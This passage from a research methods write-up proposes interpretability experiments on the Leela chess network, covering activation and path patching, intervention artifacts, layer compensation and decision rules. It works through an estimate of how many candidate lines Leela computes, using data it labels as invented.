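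The experimenter can also refute A partway through the run, by patching the square where A's follow-up lands. Patching at several layers would show how late Leela can still switch to B, and the logit lens would show whether B's rank rises at the same time. The experimenter should read the logits after the last attention stage as well as at the output, because the final processing stage can hide an effect. Sandmann and colleagues found that the right move still ranked first after the last attention stage in 63.4% of the puzzles that Leela solves partway through the run but gets wrong at the output.

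### Patching in both directions

Cruz and Jenner's team patched activations from a spoiled position into the original, which tests whether the network needs the original information. Patching in the opposite direction tests whether that information is enough to restore the result. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that these tests can lead to different conclusions.

Spoiling one of two winning first moves may leave Leela's value output high, as it did in Jenner's informal trial. Spoiling both lines and then restoring one would reveal that line's contribution. With the opponent's replies, spoiling either line should have an effect, because a move has to work against all of them. Restoring only one line has no effect while the other reply still refutes the move.

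A narrower version, *path patching*, changes only what one component receives from another. It can show whether information about B's line reaches A's landing square directly or through an intermediate component. Researchers should use half the positions to find such routes and the other half to test them.

### When an intervention misleads

Patching can produce combinations of activations that the network never produces itself. For example, combining the horizontal coordinate of one point on a circle with the vertical coordinate of another can give a point 1.41 times as far from the center as either original. Replacing the activations at one of Leela's 64 squares similarly combines parts of two different chess positions.

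Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how this can produce a false confirmation. They built a small network that sorts inputs into two classes, then added the average difference in activations between the classes to examples of the second. The network reassigned all of them to the first class, but in one case it did so through a unit that is inactive for every natural input. When they moved the altered activations back into the natural range, the effect disappeared. A patch could likewise shift Leela's preference from A to B through a mechanism that Leela never uses in play.

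The best protection is to require that patches and board edits agree. If patching B's line changes D but editing the board to spoil the same line doesn't, the patch isn't good evidence of comparison. The experimenter should also repeat each patch in many positions and report how far the patched activations are from natural ones. Grant and colleagues reduced that distance with an extra training objective, but they caution that this only lowers the risk. They also have no general way to tell harmful departures from natural activations from harmless ones.

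Networks can also compensate for damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the contribution of one attention layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter language model while it recalled facts. In response, a later attention layer often contributed more, and some late stages that normally push down the leading answer pushed it down less. For middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a component that contributes 1.0 to a logit would appear to contribute only 0.3 when removed.

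To detect compensation, the experimenter can measure each ablation twice, once letting later layers respond and once holding their outputs at the original values. A small effect in the first case and a large one in the second would mean that other components had compensated. Cutting several of the links between two lines at the same time would also help. Editing the board avoids the problem because it leaves the network intact.

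Compensation also occurs in undamaged networks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one added. The paper describes this as layers proposing features and later layers rejecting some of them. These rejected features need not be candidate moves, since a feature that lasts for one layer need not represent a line of play. If Leela's layers also correct each other, a rival move could appear and vanish for reasons unrelated to its outcome. The third measurement should therefore count a new line only if it lasts for at least two layers and appears much more often after a real refutation than after a placebo edit.

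### Rules for reading the results

The experimenter should fix the rules before running the tests on Leela. An effect counts as detected if it is larger than 95% of the placebo effects, which sets the false-alarm rate at 5%. The four hypotheses then predict the following, with hypothesis 3 divided into its two forms:

| Hypothesis | Lines whose outcomes matter in one position | Effect of B's outcome on A relative to C | After an edit refutes A |
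|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Rules of thumb | None | None | No line appears |
| 1: One line | One | None | No second line appears |
| 2: Separate lines | Two or more | None | B's line was already present |
| 3: Compared in parallel | Two or more | A gains when B gets worse | B's line was already present |
| 3: Compared in turn | One while A is good | None while A is good | B's line appears after A's, and its outcome starts to matter |

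"None" needs a numerical limit, because no experiment can measure an effect of exactly zero. Suppose D is always at least 50% of the fall in B's own logit in the control networks that compare in parallel. The experimenter might then accept comparison if the 95% confidence interval for this percentage is entirely above 25%, and separate lines if it is entirely below 25% and at least two outcomes matter. If the interval includes 25%, the result is undecided. Using a percentage also allows for the difference in scale between Leela's logits and those of the small networks.

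### Estimating the number of lines

Suppose the experimenter tests all three lines in 200 positions and counts how many outcomes affect the logits of their own first moves. These numbers are invented:

| Lines detected | Positions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 90 |
| 2 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 |

The average is 1.45 detected lines per position, but the test misses some lines and raises some false alarms. Suppose it detects 80% of the lines that the control networks are known to compute, and gives a false alarm for 5% of the others. If Leela computes N of the three lines on average, the expected count is

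0.8N + 0.05(3 − N).

Setting this equal to 1.45 gives N = 1.30/0.75, or about 1.73.

The variation between positions gives this estimate a standard error of 0.076. If each detection rate comes from 400 independent tests, the uncertainty in those rates raises the standard error to 0.091. The 95% confidence interval is then 1.73 ± 0.18, or about 1.55 to 1.91 lines.

The individual counts test whether Leela follows only one line at a time. If it followed exactly one line in every position, false alarms would produce two or more detections in about 16 of the 200 positions. The invented data have 90. Leela could follow one line per position and still produce that many only if the false-alarm rate were about 32% instead of 5%. After correction for missed lines and false alarms, the whole table suggests that Leela computes one line in about 42% of positions, two in 41% and three in 17%.

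The estimate of 1.73 lines is less certain than the rejection of a single line. If Leela's lines are harder to detect than those of the small networks, and the test finds only 60% of them, the same data give an estimate of 2.36. That is far outside the confidence interval, which covers only random error. The correction also assumes that the test misses each line independently, but a line with little influence is probably easier to miss. Finally, the estimate covers only the three lines that the experimenter edited, and Leela may compute others.

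The experimenter uses the 90 positions with at least two detected lines to decide between separate lines and parallel comparison. Suppose that spoiling B, the strongest rival of the leading move A, lowers B's logit by 2.0 on average, and that D averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard error is 1.2/√90, or about 0.13, so the 95% interval for D is −0.15 to 0.35. As a share of the fall in B's logit, that is −7% to 17%, ignoring the small uncertainty in the fall. The whole interval is below 25%, so under the rule, the result supports separate lines in these positions.

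The experimenter would repeat the test in the 90 positions with one detected line, this time with that line refuted. If B's outcome began to matter, and B's line appeared after A's, Leela would be comparing moves one after another in those positions.

### What would remain undecided

Leela could still pass the tests for comparison by using stored patterns, because researchers don't have a complete list of the patterns it has learned and so can't be sure that a position is unfamiliar to it. Leela might also use a method that none of the four programs represents, such as comparing groups of similar moves. The tests could then place it in the wrong row of the table.

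The experiment also works only with cleanly separated lines, but lines in ordinary games often share pieces. Even a clear result would therefore not show how often Leela compares lines in normal play. Testing a language model would also require new controls and a reliable way to judge where each line leads, which Stockfish provides in chess.
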